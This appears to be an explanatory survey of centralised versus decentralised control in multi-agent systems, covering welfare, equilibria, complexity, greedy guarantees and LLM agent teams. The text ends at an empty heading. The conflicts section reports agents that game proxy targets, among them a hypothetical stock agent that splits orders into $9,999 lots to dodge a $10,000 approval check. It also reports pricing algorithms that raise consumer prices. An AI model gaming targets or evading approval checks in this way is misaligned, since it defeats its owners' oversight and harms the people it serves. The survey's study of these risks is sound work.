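# Centralised versus decentralised control in multi-agent systems under misaligned objectives

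## What do centralised and decentralised control mean, and whose aims can conflict?

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, or agents, whose choices affect one another. The agents may be people, firms, robots or computer programs. Under centralised control, one controller chooses what every agent does. Under decentralised control, each agent chooses for itself, even if it consults the others first. Air traffic control is close to centralised, while pedestrians crossing a busy station are close to decentralised.

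*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that much of the research on cooperation between AI systems assumes that all the agents share one goal. Without that assumption, centralised and decentralised control are harder to compare. A central controller can steer a group away from a bad outcome that its members would have reached separately, but a controller with the wrong aim can use the same power to make the whole group act against its own interests.

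### Agents, joint plans and welfare

Each agent picks an action, such as a route, a price or a piece of code to write. A joint plan consists of one action for each agent. Each agent has a payoff, a number that measures how well the outcome serves that agent's own aim. Agents may need a controller because each payoff depends on the whole joint plan, not only on the agent's own action.

Welfare, written W, measures how far a group of agents achieves its objectives. Hammond and colleagues use the word in this narrow sense, which may have little to do with anyone's wellbeing. Welfare is usually the sum of the agents' payoffs. With n agents and a joint plan a, W(a) = u₁(a) + … + uₙ(a), where uᵢ is the payoff of agent i. This sum does not account for how payoffs are distributed among the agents.

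A controller is an agent or program that chooses or directs the actions of others, called its subordinates. It has its own objective, which ranks the joint plans from best to worst. A controller is aligned if its ranking matches the ranking by welfare W. Only the order matters, so a controller that maximises twice W is as well aligned as one that maximises W.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) illustrates this with two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but congestion lowers that value by 3 for each car if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beach road.

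| Joint plan | First car | Second car | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take the motorway | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| First motorway, second beach road | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| First beach road, second motorway | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Both take the beach road | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each car chooses for itself, both take the motorway, because it scores higher whatever the other car does (3 against 2, or 6 against 0). This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a joint plan from which no agent gains by changing only its own action. A Nash equilibrium need not be the best plan for the group, and some games have several.

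An aligned controller would send one car along the beach road and raise W from 6 to 8. The difference of 2 is the coordination gain, the welfare an aligned controller adds over what the agents reach separately. (Economists call the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the best plan, here 6 to 8, the price of anarchy.) But the car on the beach road now gets 2 instead of 3. So even an aligned controller may give an order that one subordinate would rather refuse, unless the car that gains hands over part of its gain.

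### Who decides, who knows, and who talks to whom

People use "centralised" to describe at least three things: who holds the right to decide, who holds the information, and how messages travel. FEE's *what does decentralization really mean*, an essay about software, splits decentralisation into how many machines a system runs on, how many people or organisations control those machines, and whether the system's data and interfaces form a single object.

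Control can be wholly central even when agents barely communicate with one another. At a big drone light show, for example, somebody chooses every path beforehand. According to *Flexible Centralization in Multi-agent Learning & Control*, an essay on the machine-learning blog Interconnects, the drones are probably just tracking GPS paths and likely have no information about their neighbours.

In *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies*, Dong, Saint-Germain and colleagues (2026) built a system that is close to the reverse. Three simulated robots head for the same goal over 30 rounds. Each has its own language model, which writes that robot's driving policy between rounds, and its own learned controller, which picks each movement. After every round, a shared board shows all three models what each robot tried and how it went, but each model writes only its own robot's next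 policy. Dong and colleagues call the system decentralised for that reason, which seems right.

A hub in the middle of a network is weak evidence of a controller. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs for teams of language-model agents, including two in which every agent exchanges messages only with a hub. In the "independent" design, the hub joins the agents' outputs end to end without comparing them. In the "centralised" design, the hub splits up the task and monitors progress, and the designer can let it override the other agents. Both designs look like a star in a diagram, but only the second has a controller, because a hub that only relays or joins messages doesn't control the other agents. Similarly, *When Agentic AI Meets Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) says that the layout of a wireless network determines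 only where someone could make coordination decisions.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) suggests finding the controller by naming the agent or voting rule that settles each kind of decision, such as who gets which sub-question, whether to accept an intermediate result, and what the final answer is. Two teams with identical message routes can be controlled differently. For example, a planner may direct specialists in one team, while the same agents criticise one another as equals in the other.

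The distinction also matters for interpreting experiments. If a planner sees more documents than the peers it competes with, its better score may come entirely from the extra documents rather than from planning. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov held the model, the tools and the prompt template fixed and varied only the coordination, across 100 forecasting questions. None of the pairwise differences among their five arrangements remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence of no difference, because they estimate that detecting even a modest difference takes about 350 forecasts per arrangement. The mathematical model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) makes the same distinction by representing separately each agent's decision rule, the signal that all agents share, the agent's private signals, and its messages to and from others.

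### The main arrangements

In the simplest case, one controller directs all the other agents. Among language-model agents, the controller is usually an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their work. Coding assistants work this way when they start several worker agents on parallel sub-tasks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with companies in mid-2026, found that few organisations were deliberately connecting their agents outside coding.

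In a hierarchy, some controllers direct other controllers. A head office sets each factory's output, the factory manager divides it among production lines, and a supervisor assigns the shifts. *When Does Hierarchy Help?* (2026), on industrial scheduling, describes the method as dividing a task into layered subproblems, with limited communication between the layers. Each controller in the middle is also a subordinate, so a hierarchy has more places where aims can conflict.

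Peers who communicate still make their own decisions, as the three robots do. Bees are harder to classify. Interconnects treats the hive as partly centralised because bees tell other bees where to go. But each forager still makes her own decisions once she leaves the hive, so if we classify systems by who holds decision rights, the hive looks more like a group of well-informed peers.

Fully independent agents do not communicate, like the two cars or rival shops that set their prices without consulting each other. Their actions can still work well together. Under a greedy algorithm, for example, each agent in turn takes the action that looks best now, without planning ahead, and for some problems mathematicians can prove a limit on how far the result falls short of the best joint plan.

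Real systems often fall between these types. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, varied the type of control with a parameter that runs from 0 to 1. At 0 a central controller handles the whole request, and at 1 a decentralised team does. At intermediate values, a coordinating program divides the request into pieces and sends each piece at random to the controller or the team, with odds set by the parameter. In five of six test settings, at least one intermediate value had a higher average accuracy than both ends. This result is suggestive at best, because the study compared thirteen intermediate values with two ends and ran each only two or three times, so luck alone would often put one of the thirteen on top. At every intermediate value, a central program still decides how to divide the work.

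### Where aims can conflict

Groups of agents can fail even when their aims don't conflict. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, then had both make way for an emergency vehicle. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. The two models shared a goal but yielded to different sides. Conflicts of aim are a separate problem and arise in three places.

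A controller's aims can conflict with those of its subordinates. Suppose the cafés on the beach road pay the company that routes the two cars. The company's best plan is then to send both cars past the cafés, which lowers W to 0, an outcome the cars would never have reached by choosing separately. A conflict can also arise when a subordinate ignores the plan and pursues its own aims. Sourbut and colleagues study a similar problem, in which a machine fails to act as its owner wishes. They distinguish failures caused by a conflict of aims, where the machine pursues something else, from failures caused by incompetence.

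Agents that openly work against the people they serve are less common in practice than agents given a badly chosen target. A proxy objective is a measurable target that stands in for what someone wants but omits part of it. An agent pursuing a proxy objective can look aligned as long as the omitted part does not matter.

Aims can conflict between subordinates of the same controller, or between agents that have no controller. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical but plausible example. A retailer has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that minimises the cash tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders three months of spare stock, and the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks everything "critical". When the cash agent demands the finance chief's approval for any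 order above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into lots of $9,999. The firm loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortages and excess stock, while both agents meet their targets. Both agents have the same owner, who wants profit from both, but they conflict because their targets are incompatible proxies for that profit.

When agents have different owners, their aims can conflict even without a proxy objective. A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as a fishery, that regrows unless users take too much, and each user has a reason to take a little more than its share. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent serves its own principal perfectly, the only Nash equilibrium can fall arbitrarily far short of the best outcome. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that separate agents for separate users often did worse than a single coordinator across four test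 environments. The causes included unfinished work and requests that never reached the agent, so conflicting aims do not explain the whole gap.

**The whole group against the people it serves.** German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research which found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The stations were not in conflict with each other, but drivers paid more. W rises if it counts only the stations' payoffs. This third conflict differs from the other two because the coordination gain comes at the expense of people outside the group, so a controller aligned with the group's welfare would leave them worse off.

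This can happen even when no single member has a bad aim. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies language-model agents that each behave well alone but act less safely as a team. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) studies teams with a business goal and reports the finding stated in its title. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) tries to make precise the question of whether such a team has a goal of its own, beyond its members' goals.

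| Conflict | Arrangement it threatens most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controller against subordinates | One controller, then a hierarchy | One wrong aim sets every action below it |
| Subordinates or agents against one another | Fully independent agents, then peers who talk | Nobody can impose the better joint plan |
| Whole group against the people it serves | One controller, or peers who talk | The better the group coordinates, the more harm it can do |

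The middle row agrees with *Risk Analysis Techniques*, which rates conflicting motives as most serious for agents with separate standing jobs and less serious for teams under an orchestrator. The distinction in the last row is a matter of degree, because pricing programs can learn to keep prices high together without exchanging messages.

These conflicts also differ in how much damage they do. A loss is catastrophic here if it is both large compared with the coordination gain and hard to reverse. When the cafés pay the routing company, the two cars lose 6, three times what an aligned controller would have added, but the passengers can cancel the service the next morning, so the loss is not catastrophic. If a fleet manager keeps every boat fishing until the stock can no longer regrow, replacing the manager will not repair the damage.

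## What does central control gain when everyone shares the same aim?

Suppose a controller and all the agents in a group aim for the highest possible W. If the controller also knows everything the agents know, it cannot do worse than they would separately, because it can order the actions they would have chosen. The coordination gain is therefore at least zero, and its size depends on how much the agents' actions affect one another. In practice, groups without a controller sometimes achieve a higher W, mostly because planning and collecting the information for it take substantial resources.

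### Why a fully informed controller cannot do worse

Let d be the joint plan that the agents reach separately, and let a stand for any possible joint plan. Since d is one of the possible plans,

max W(a) ≥ W(d).

The same reasoning applies when agents act repeatedly on observations only they can see. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that turns its observations so far into its next action. A controller that receives everyone's observations can apply all the policies itself and tell each agent what to do. If the agents choose at random, the controller can use the same probabilities, or it can pick the best of the joint plans that the random choice might have produced, which is at least as good as the average.

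Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, base a measure on this argument. Their "price of decentralization" is the extra cost of decentralised control as a share of C*, the lowest cost a controller could reach: (C_dec − C*) / C*. It cannot be negative, because C* is the minimum.

The guarantee holds only for a controller that has all the information and finds the best plan. A controller that misses some observations, or stops at the first decent plan it finds, can do worse than the agents would have done on their own.

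### The gain comes from interactions

If each agent's contribution to welfare depends only on its own action, then W(a) = f₁(a₁) + … + fₙ(aₙ). Changing one agent's action changes only that agent's term, so the group reaches maximum welfare when each agent maximises its own term, and a controller cannot improve on that. Without congestion, both cars in the motorway example would take the motorway and W would be 12, the maximum.

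When the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do, agents can fail even if they share the same aim. Researchers often illustrate this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward shown in the table.

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
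| First agent: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the agents do not know the table and have to learn it by trial and error. While the second agent is still choosing actions at random, the first earns an average of about −6.3 from A and 1.7 from C, so A looks much worse. If both start at C, they can raise the payoff one step at a time, from 5 to 6 and then to 7, when both play B. They stop there because an agent that switches to A alone lowers the payoff to −30. Both playing B is a Nash equilibrium, even though both agents would prefer the payoff of 11.

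A controller that treats the nine cells as nine options can try them all and keep the best. If both agents could read the table, they would also find the payoff of 11 without a controller, so the coordination gain in this game comes from the agents not knowing the payoffs. But when "both left" and "both right" are equally good, even two perfectly informed agents need some way to settle on the same one, as with the two language models that had learned different driving conventions.

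### Nine agents that could not split up

Sometimes the best plan needs agents in identical positions to do different things. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested this with language models that each had one job to run on one of two simulated servers. In the main test, code moved 16 agents through the first three rounds, leaving nine unfinished jobs and one last decision. Server A could then process six jobs and server B two, so a controller could finish eight of the nine, for example by sending seven to A and two to B. The nine agents with unfinished jobs received identical prompts and could not see one another's current choices.

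Agents in this position have no way to decide who goes where. If each of them chooses A independently with the same probability, the best probability is about 0.74, and the group finishes 7.40 jobs on average. The average is below eight because too many agents sometimes choose the same server. If each agent cares only about its own job, each chooses A with probability 0.81 in equilibrium, and the expected total is slightly lower, at 7.29.

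The agents in the experiment did not share a group aim; each had instructions to get its own job done. Of the 0.71-job gap between the equilibrium and the controller's plan, 0.11 comes from self-interest and 0.60 from the inability to split up, so nine agents with a perfectly shared aim would still lose the 0.60.

Actual models did worse than either calculation. When all the agents had seen a record showing that A was working, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and finished about 6.0 jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite leaned towards the smaller server and finished 4.88. In a separate test, Ezaki and colleagues told Luna and Haiku how many agents remained, but this did not stop the crowding.

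Sol and Gemini finished more jobs when the agents in a group had something to differ by. Both finished 7.25 jobs when each agent saw a different number, with no instruction about what to do with it, compared with 5.12 and 5.50 respectively when all nine saw the same number. Haiku ignored the numbers and Luna barely reacted to them. With an explicit rule that agents with numbers below 0.22 go to B and the rest go to A, Sol and Haiku both finished 7.46. They still fell short of eight because the count of low numbers varied from group to group. A controller that assigns the jobs directly avoids this variation.

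Ezaki and colleagues propose testing such a coordinator but did not run one. In their setting, it would probably also find out sooner that a server had recovered. Server A had been down, and the status report still listed it as unavailable after it recovered. In one test with 12 jobs left, agents that had no description of how A might recover never tried it in 1,152 decisions. They had reason to avoid it, because an agent that tries A gives up its chance of a place at B. A controller with 12 jobs could fill both places at B and lose nothing by sending the other ten jobs to A, so it would have discovered the recovery at once.

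The gain from central control disappears when there is slack. Luna and Haiku lost nothing by crowding onto A when six jobs were left instead of nine, or when there was one more round to go.

### What a central plan costs

If each of n agents has m possible actions, there are mⁿ joint plans. Four machine parts with three possible actions each have 3⁴ = 81 joint plans for a single moment, and a hundred such parts have about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Agents that decide separately each compare only m actions. A greedy algorithm also avoids the full search, though it can miss the best plan.

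The controller also has to collect each agent's observations and deliver orders before they go out of date. This takes little communication when someone can set the whole plan in advance, as for a drone show, but much more when the agents keep discovering things as they go.

Complexity theorists have worked out how hard it is to find the best plan under different assumptions about what each decision-maker can observe. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the world moves between states with probabilities that depend on the latest actions. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) settled the cases with one controller, and *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein, 2002) settled the case with several agents that share a reward. The results below are for planning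 over a limited number of steps.

| Who sees what | Difficulty of finding the best plan |
|---|---|
| One controller sees the full state | P-complete: solvable in polynomial time |
| One controller sees only partial signals | PSPACE-complete: probably not solvable in polynomial time |
| Two or more agents each act on their own partial signals | NEXP-complete: provably not solvable in polynomial time |

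These results measure time against the size of the problem's full description, including its list of joint states. That list usually grows exponentially with the number of agents, so even the problem in the first row can take too long to solve for large groups.

The best decentralised plan is harder to find than the best central one (last row), and it can't be any better. A controller that pools all the signals can summarise them as a single probability distribution over the possible states and plan from that. Agents with separate signals have no common distribution, so the planner must choose a rule for every history that each agent might see, and each rule has to fit the other agents' rules. People usually decentralise to make a problem easier, and this works in practice because they give up on the best plan and let each agent learn a decent one.

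### How much of the gain do learned controllers reach?

Most comparisons of large decentralised systems measure them against rules of thumb, which doesn't show how far they are from the best plan. Bhustali and colleagues instead chose a maintenance problem small enough to solve almost exactly. It has four components, the most that the near-exact central solver could handle, and they wear out at different rates. The system works as long as at least k of the four work. Each component has its own agent, which at every step does nothing, inspects the component or repairs it. All the agents try to minimise the same total cost, made up of repairs, inspections, a fixed charge for sending anyone out, and the expected cost of a system failure.

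Bhustali and colleagues found that decentralised learners came within 0.3% of the central optimum on average when all four components had to work (a series system). The gap widened with redundancy, reaching 10.3% when only one component had to work. The pattern held when the researchers removed the call-out charge and when they lowered the penalty for failure.

The reason is the one given above for additive welfare. In a series system, every component needs maintenance whatever happens to the others, and when failures are rare the total risk is roughly the sum of the separate risks. With full redundancy, the value of repairing one component depends on whether anyone is repairing the rest. The near-optimal plan maintains components 1 and 2 and lets the two expensive ones fail. A method that lets agents share information only during training produced a version of this plan. Agents 1 and 2 repaired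 their components in staggered five-step cycles while agents 3 and 4 did nothing, and the result was within 6.3% of the optimum.

The 10.3% is best read as an upper estimate of the loss from relying on local information, because it also includes the effect of the learners' mistakes. Centralised learners also made mistakes. One that learned a single policy for all four components maintained only component 2 in its worst run on the most redundant system. Another central method gave every agent the full information but chose the four actions separately. Even its best run maintained only component 2, and in the Climb Game it repeatedly ended up with a payoff of 7, while the learners that chose a joint action reached 11. So giving every agent the full information is not enough if their actions are still chosen separately.

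de Kock, Pretorius and Shock (2025), in *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?*, asked how far full centralisation can go on modern hardware. They compared one learner that controlled every agent with a separate learner for each agent, and used the same learning algorithm for both. They built larger versions of the Climb Game, with up to seven agents and eight actions each, which makes about two million joint plans. Given enough training, the central learner found the optimum, while the independent learners got stuck on worse outcomes. In another game, which mainly tested whether the agents would stumble on a rare reward, independent learners explored about as well.

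The central learner also kept up on a small foraging benchmark. On larger benchmarks, a robotic warehouse and a combat game based on StarCraft, it learned too little from each trial and needed too much memory. De Kock and colleagues conclude that full centralisation works only at small scale. Their paper is short and tests one family of algorithms, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

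Partly centralised control may capture most of the gain. *Learning to crawl* (Gagliardi and Seminara, 2025) simulates a crawler loosely based on an octopus arm, with a row of suckers joined by springs. A wave of contraction runs along the body by itself, and the crawler only decides which suckers stick to the ground at each moment. It learns by trial and error, with the speed of the whole body as the reward, so all the suckers share one aim.

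Independent suckers, each sensing only the springs next to it, learned to crawl, but jerkily. A single controller that sensed every spring and directed every sucker moved the crawler faster and more smoothly, and it coped better when individual suckers failed. Coping with failed suckers is a different kind of robustness from surviving the loss of the controller.

The computing resources needed for central control rose exponentially with the number of suckers, because the learning method stores a score for every combination of sensed state and action. For a row of 12 suckers and 11 springs, a single controller needs 2¹¹ × 2¹² entries, or about 8.4 million, while 12 independent suckers need at most 96 in total. Training runs for the single controller took at least 100,000 to a million steps, against about 50,000 for independent suckers. Gagliardi and Seminara also gave the crawler a few control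 centres, each controlling a group of neighbouring suckers. This came close to the speed and robustness of full central control with a small part of the computing resources. It presumably works because a sucker is affected most by its neighbours, and it might not carry over to groups in which every agent affects every other.

### Teams of language models

Language-model agents have a different kind of overhead, because they exchange information in sentences that take time to write and read. Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations, combining nine models with five designs on six sets of tasks (two of the sets used only eight of the models). The designs were a single agent, the orchestrator-led and independent teams described earlier, teams of peers that debate, and a hybrid. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each team member had less to work with.

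The headline results, which run from +80.8% to −70.0%, compare a team with a single agent, so they don't measure what an orchestrator adds to a team. The table shows the change in success rate relative to one agent for three of the team designs.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Team with an orchestrator | Peers who debate | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
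| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

The orchestrator's team beat the independent agents on all five of these task sets. It did better than the debating peers on two and worse on three, mostly by small margins. On the sixth set, command-line work, the orchestrator's team did 19.2% worse than a single agent, while the independent agents did 1.7% better. These results suggest that communication mattered more than whether anyone was in charge. The figures for software repair and command-line work come from only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences there mean little.

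The two extremes fit the copying argument. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one memory, so it is the closest thing in this study to a fully informed controller. To craft an item in Minecraft, it looks up the recipe, moves the blocks and crafts. An orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although the first two jobs were hardly needed and the steps had to happen in order. In financial analysis, separate agents could read the news, the company filings and the operating data at the same time, and each had something useful to report. An orchestrator could in principle copy a single agent's plan by doing all the work itself, but these orchestrators divided the work whether or not it helped.

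The average change across all tasks and team designs was −0.3%. Teams with an orchestrator averaged 27.7 reasoning turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also report that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less room for improvement while multiple agents still have to spend effort coordinating. But the evidence for this threshold is limited. It comes from one regression term, the interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents. After accounting for the fact that the 260 configurations cover only six sets of tasks, Kim and colleagues describe this term as a directional pattern, not a confirmed effect. There are also exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Debating peers gained 5.6% on office tasks even though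 a single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and orchestrators did badly on command-line work even though a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

The models in this study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are much less capable than those of late 2026. If the ceiling is real, teams help newer models less on these tasks, though people will also give them harder ones.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents "amplify" errors by a factor of 17.2, and teams with an orchestrator by 4.4. These factors are estimates, based on the text the agents produced while working, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not of how many answers were wrong. A single agent already failed about half of the tasks, so a team could not fail 17 times as often. When Kim and colleagues compare the share of failed tasks directly, teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as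 often as a single agent. The factors also did not help to predict success once the regression included the other measures of coordination. A later section covers how mistakes pass from one agent to another.

### When a network beats the centre

In experiments by Benjamin and Abate (2025), agents without a central controller learned faster than agents with one, although all of them shared the same aim. The paper, *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, simulated 500 agents on a grid. The agents had to gather in one place in two of the six tasks and spread out in the other four. Each agent regularly updated its policy from its own experience. Because that experience depended partly on chance, some updates were good and others poor.

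In the centralised version, the whole population received one arbitrary agent's update, good or bad. In the networked version, each agent first tried out its new policy for a while and recorded the reward it earned. It then sent the policy and its score to its neighbours, and each agent either kept its own policy or adopted one it had received, with higher-scoring policies more likely to be chosen. Good updates therefore replaced poor ones. Benjamin and Abate prove that this raises welfare faster, on average, than the centralised version under certain assumptions, including that the scores rank the policies correctly and that the whole network ends up with one policy.

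In the four spreading-out tasks, networked agents clearly beat the central learner at every communication range. In the two gathering tasks, they beat it only when they could communicate over long distances. Agents that learned entirely alone hardly improved on any task.

This is consistent with the copying argument, because the central learner was a weak one that never compared the 500 updates. A controller that collected all the scores and sent out the best update would do at least as well as a network that settles on a single policy, but it would have to gather 500 evaluations at every step, whereas the network compares them through local messages. Even this controller might do worse than a network in the spreading-out tasks if it gave every agent the same policy. Networks with a shorter range generally did better in those tasks because they kept some variety among the agents. To match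 them, a controller would have to choose different policies for different agents, which brings back the exponential number of joint plans.

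## How close can greedy local choices come to a planned optimum?

A greedy algorithm lets a group of agents avoid searching through every joint plan. But an early agent may do a task that a later agent could have done just as well, and leave undone a task that only the early agent could do.

Suppose again that every agent wants the highest possible W. If the agents' actions have diminishing returns, the greedy algorithm always reaches at least half of the best possible W, and no fast planning method can guarantee more than about 63%. But greedy choices can do arbitrarily badly when actions raise W only in combination, and they often do badly when the action that raises W most now makes later actions less valuable.

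### Taking turns

Grimsman, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization*, study a version of the algorithm for groups of agents:

1. The agents line up in some order. The guarantee below holds for any order.
2. The first agent takes the action that gives the highest W on its own.
3. Each later agent learns what all the earlier agents chose. It works out how much each of its own actions would add to W, given those choices, and takes the one that adds most.
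4. The algorithm stops when the last agent has chosen. Nobody revises an earlier choice.

No controller picks the joint plan, so control is decentralised. But every agent has to know all the earlier choices and be able to calculate W, which is demanding in a large group.

The guarantee depends on W being submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. Let W(S) be the welfare when the agents have taken only the actions in the set S. W is submodular if, for every set A contained in a larger set B, and every action x outside B,

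W(A ∪ {x}) − W(A) ≥ W(B ∪ {x}) − W(B).

An action never adds more value to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The guarantee also requires W to be zero when nobody acts and to be monotone, meaning that it never falls when someone adds an action.

Covering an area is the standard example of diminishing returns. If one camera already films part of a square, a second camera adds only the part the first misses. Searching works similarly. Suppose a target is worth 8 and each drone sent after it has an independent one-in-two chance of finding it. The first drone adds 4 to expected welfare, the second adds 2 and the third adds 1.

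### The one-half guarantee

Let g₁, …, gₙ be the greedy choices and G the set of all of them. Let o₁, …, oₙ be the agents' actions in the best joint plan, and O the set of those. Write Eᵢ for the choices made before agent i's turn, and Δ(x | S) for the amount that action x adds to W when the agents have already taken the actions in S. Then

W(O) ≤ W(G ∪ O), because extra actions never lower W,

W(G ∪ O) ≤ W(G) + Σᵢ Δ(oᵢ | Eᵢ), because each oᵢ adds at least as much to the small set Eᵢ as to a larger set containing it,

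Σᵢ Δ(oᵢ | Eᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ Δ(gᵢ | Eᵢ), because agent i could have taken oᵢ and chose gᵢ instead.

The last sum is W(G), added up one agent at a time. So W(O) ≤ 2W(G), and the greedy plan achieves at least half the optimal value.

A case with two agents shows that the bound cannot be any higher. Agent 1 can cover site a or site b, agent 2 can cover only site a, and each site is worth 1. If agent 1 chooses first, it may pick a, since the sites are worth the same. Agent 2 then has nothing to add, and the group covers one site, while the best plan covers two. A tie isn't needed for this to happen. If b is worth 0.99, agent 1 will pick a, and the group gets 1 out of a possible 1.99. If agent 2 goes first, it takes a, agent 1 takes b, and the greedy plan is the best one, although the guarantee is the same for both orders.

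Most problems are less extreme. In an illustrative four-agent coverage problem from Grimsman and colleagues, the best plan scores 9 and the greedy plan scores 8.

A measure called curvature makes the guarantee more precise. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, calculate it by dividing what each action adds when every other action is already in place by what it is worth alone. The curvature c is 1 minus the smallest of these ratios. If W is additive, actions never lose value and c is 0. If some action can become worthless, as covering site a does, c is 1. The greedy algorithm guarantees 1/(1 + c) of the optimum, according to *Effective Policy Learning for Multi-Agent Online Coordination Beyond Submodular Objectives* (2025). That is 100% for additive welfare, consistent with the earlier argument about separate contributions,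 and 50% in the worst case.

### What a planner can guarantee

A controller could solve the two-site problem by trying both joint plans. Large groups have too many joint plans to try, so the fair comparison is between greedy local choices and the best planning method that runs in a reasonable time.

Sometimes the greedy algorithm is already that method. Suppose n agents all choose from the same list of actions, as when identical sensors can each go to any of a thousand sites. At any point, adding all n actions from the best plan would close the gap between the current W and the optimum. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those actions would close at least 1/n of the gap alone, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After n turns, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the optimum, which is 25% for two agents, 35% for ten, and never more than 1/e, or about 36.8%. The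 greedy algorithm therefore guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, of the optimum.

The argument fails when agents have different lists. In the two-site problem, only agent 1 can cover b, so b stays uncovered once agent 1 has chosen a. A central program can still guarantee 1 − 1/e with a method called continuous greedy, which delays committing to actions. It starts every action's probability at zero and raises the probabilities in small steps, always favouring the actions that would increase expected welfare fastest. If the first step raises the probability that each agent goes to a, that site is then partly covered. Agent 1 would now add slightly more at b, so every later step raises its probability of going there. At the end, the program converts the probabilities into definite actions. Dutta and colleagues point out that continuous greedy takes far more computing than the simple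 greedy algorithm, which is why the simple one remains standard for large problems.

No fast method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e for every problem of this type, but this limit depends on assumptions. In one version, the planner can learn about W only by asking for its value at particular plans. As *An Optimal Approximation for Submodular Maximization under a Matroid Constraint* (2018) recounts, mathematicians proved in the 1970s that beating 1 − 1/e in this setting requires a number of questions that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. In the other version, the planner has an explicit description of W. Uriel Feige showed that beating 1 − 1/e is then NP-hard, a result that *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012) cites. This second limit therefore holds unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem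 whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Hardly anyone expects that, but nobody has ruled it out. OpenAI and Anthropic both proved a related algebraic conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, in November 2026, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not settle P versus NP.

Both versions concern the worst case, and neither limits a controller with unlimited time or a group small enough to search completely. A planner that knows the curvature c of its problem can often guarantee more, as the table shows. The best possible guarantee for a fast method is then 1 − c/e.

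| Curvature c | Agents taking turns, 1/(1 + c) | Best possible fast method, 1 − c/e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |

In the lower two rows, the guarantee for central planning is therefore 13 to 15 percentage points higher. The actual difference on a given problem may be larger, smaller or reversed.

Getting close to the optimum is also hard for planners when extra actions can lower W, for example because robots get in each other's way. For this case, Dutta and colleagues list 40.1% of the optimum as the best known guarantee for a fast method, and 25% for a simple greedy method that first discards some options at random. According to *Stronger Hardness for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2026), no fast method can guarantee more than 8/17, or about 47%.

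*On Mobile Ad Hoc Networks for Coverage of Partially Observable Worlds* (Meriaux, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared centralised and decentralised control of robots in 1,500 simulated floor plans that the robots had not seen before. Together, the robots had to watch the whole floor while staying connected by lines of sight. In one method, a central planner placed robots one at a time at corners that had come into view. In the other, the robots made their own decisions using local information and short messages. Meriaux and colleagues found the decentralised robots competitive with the central planner. But the planner worked step by step from an incomplete map, so the result is weak evidence of how close either method came to the best plan.

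### When agents see only some of the earlier choices

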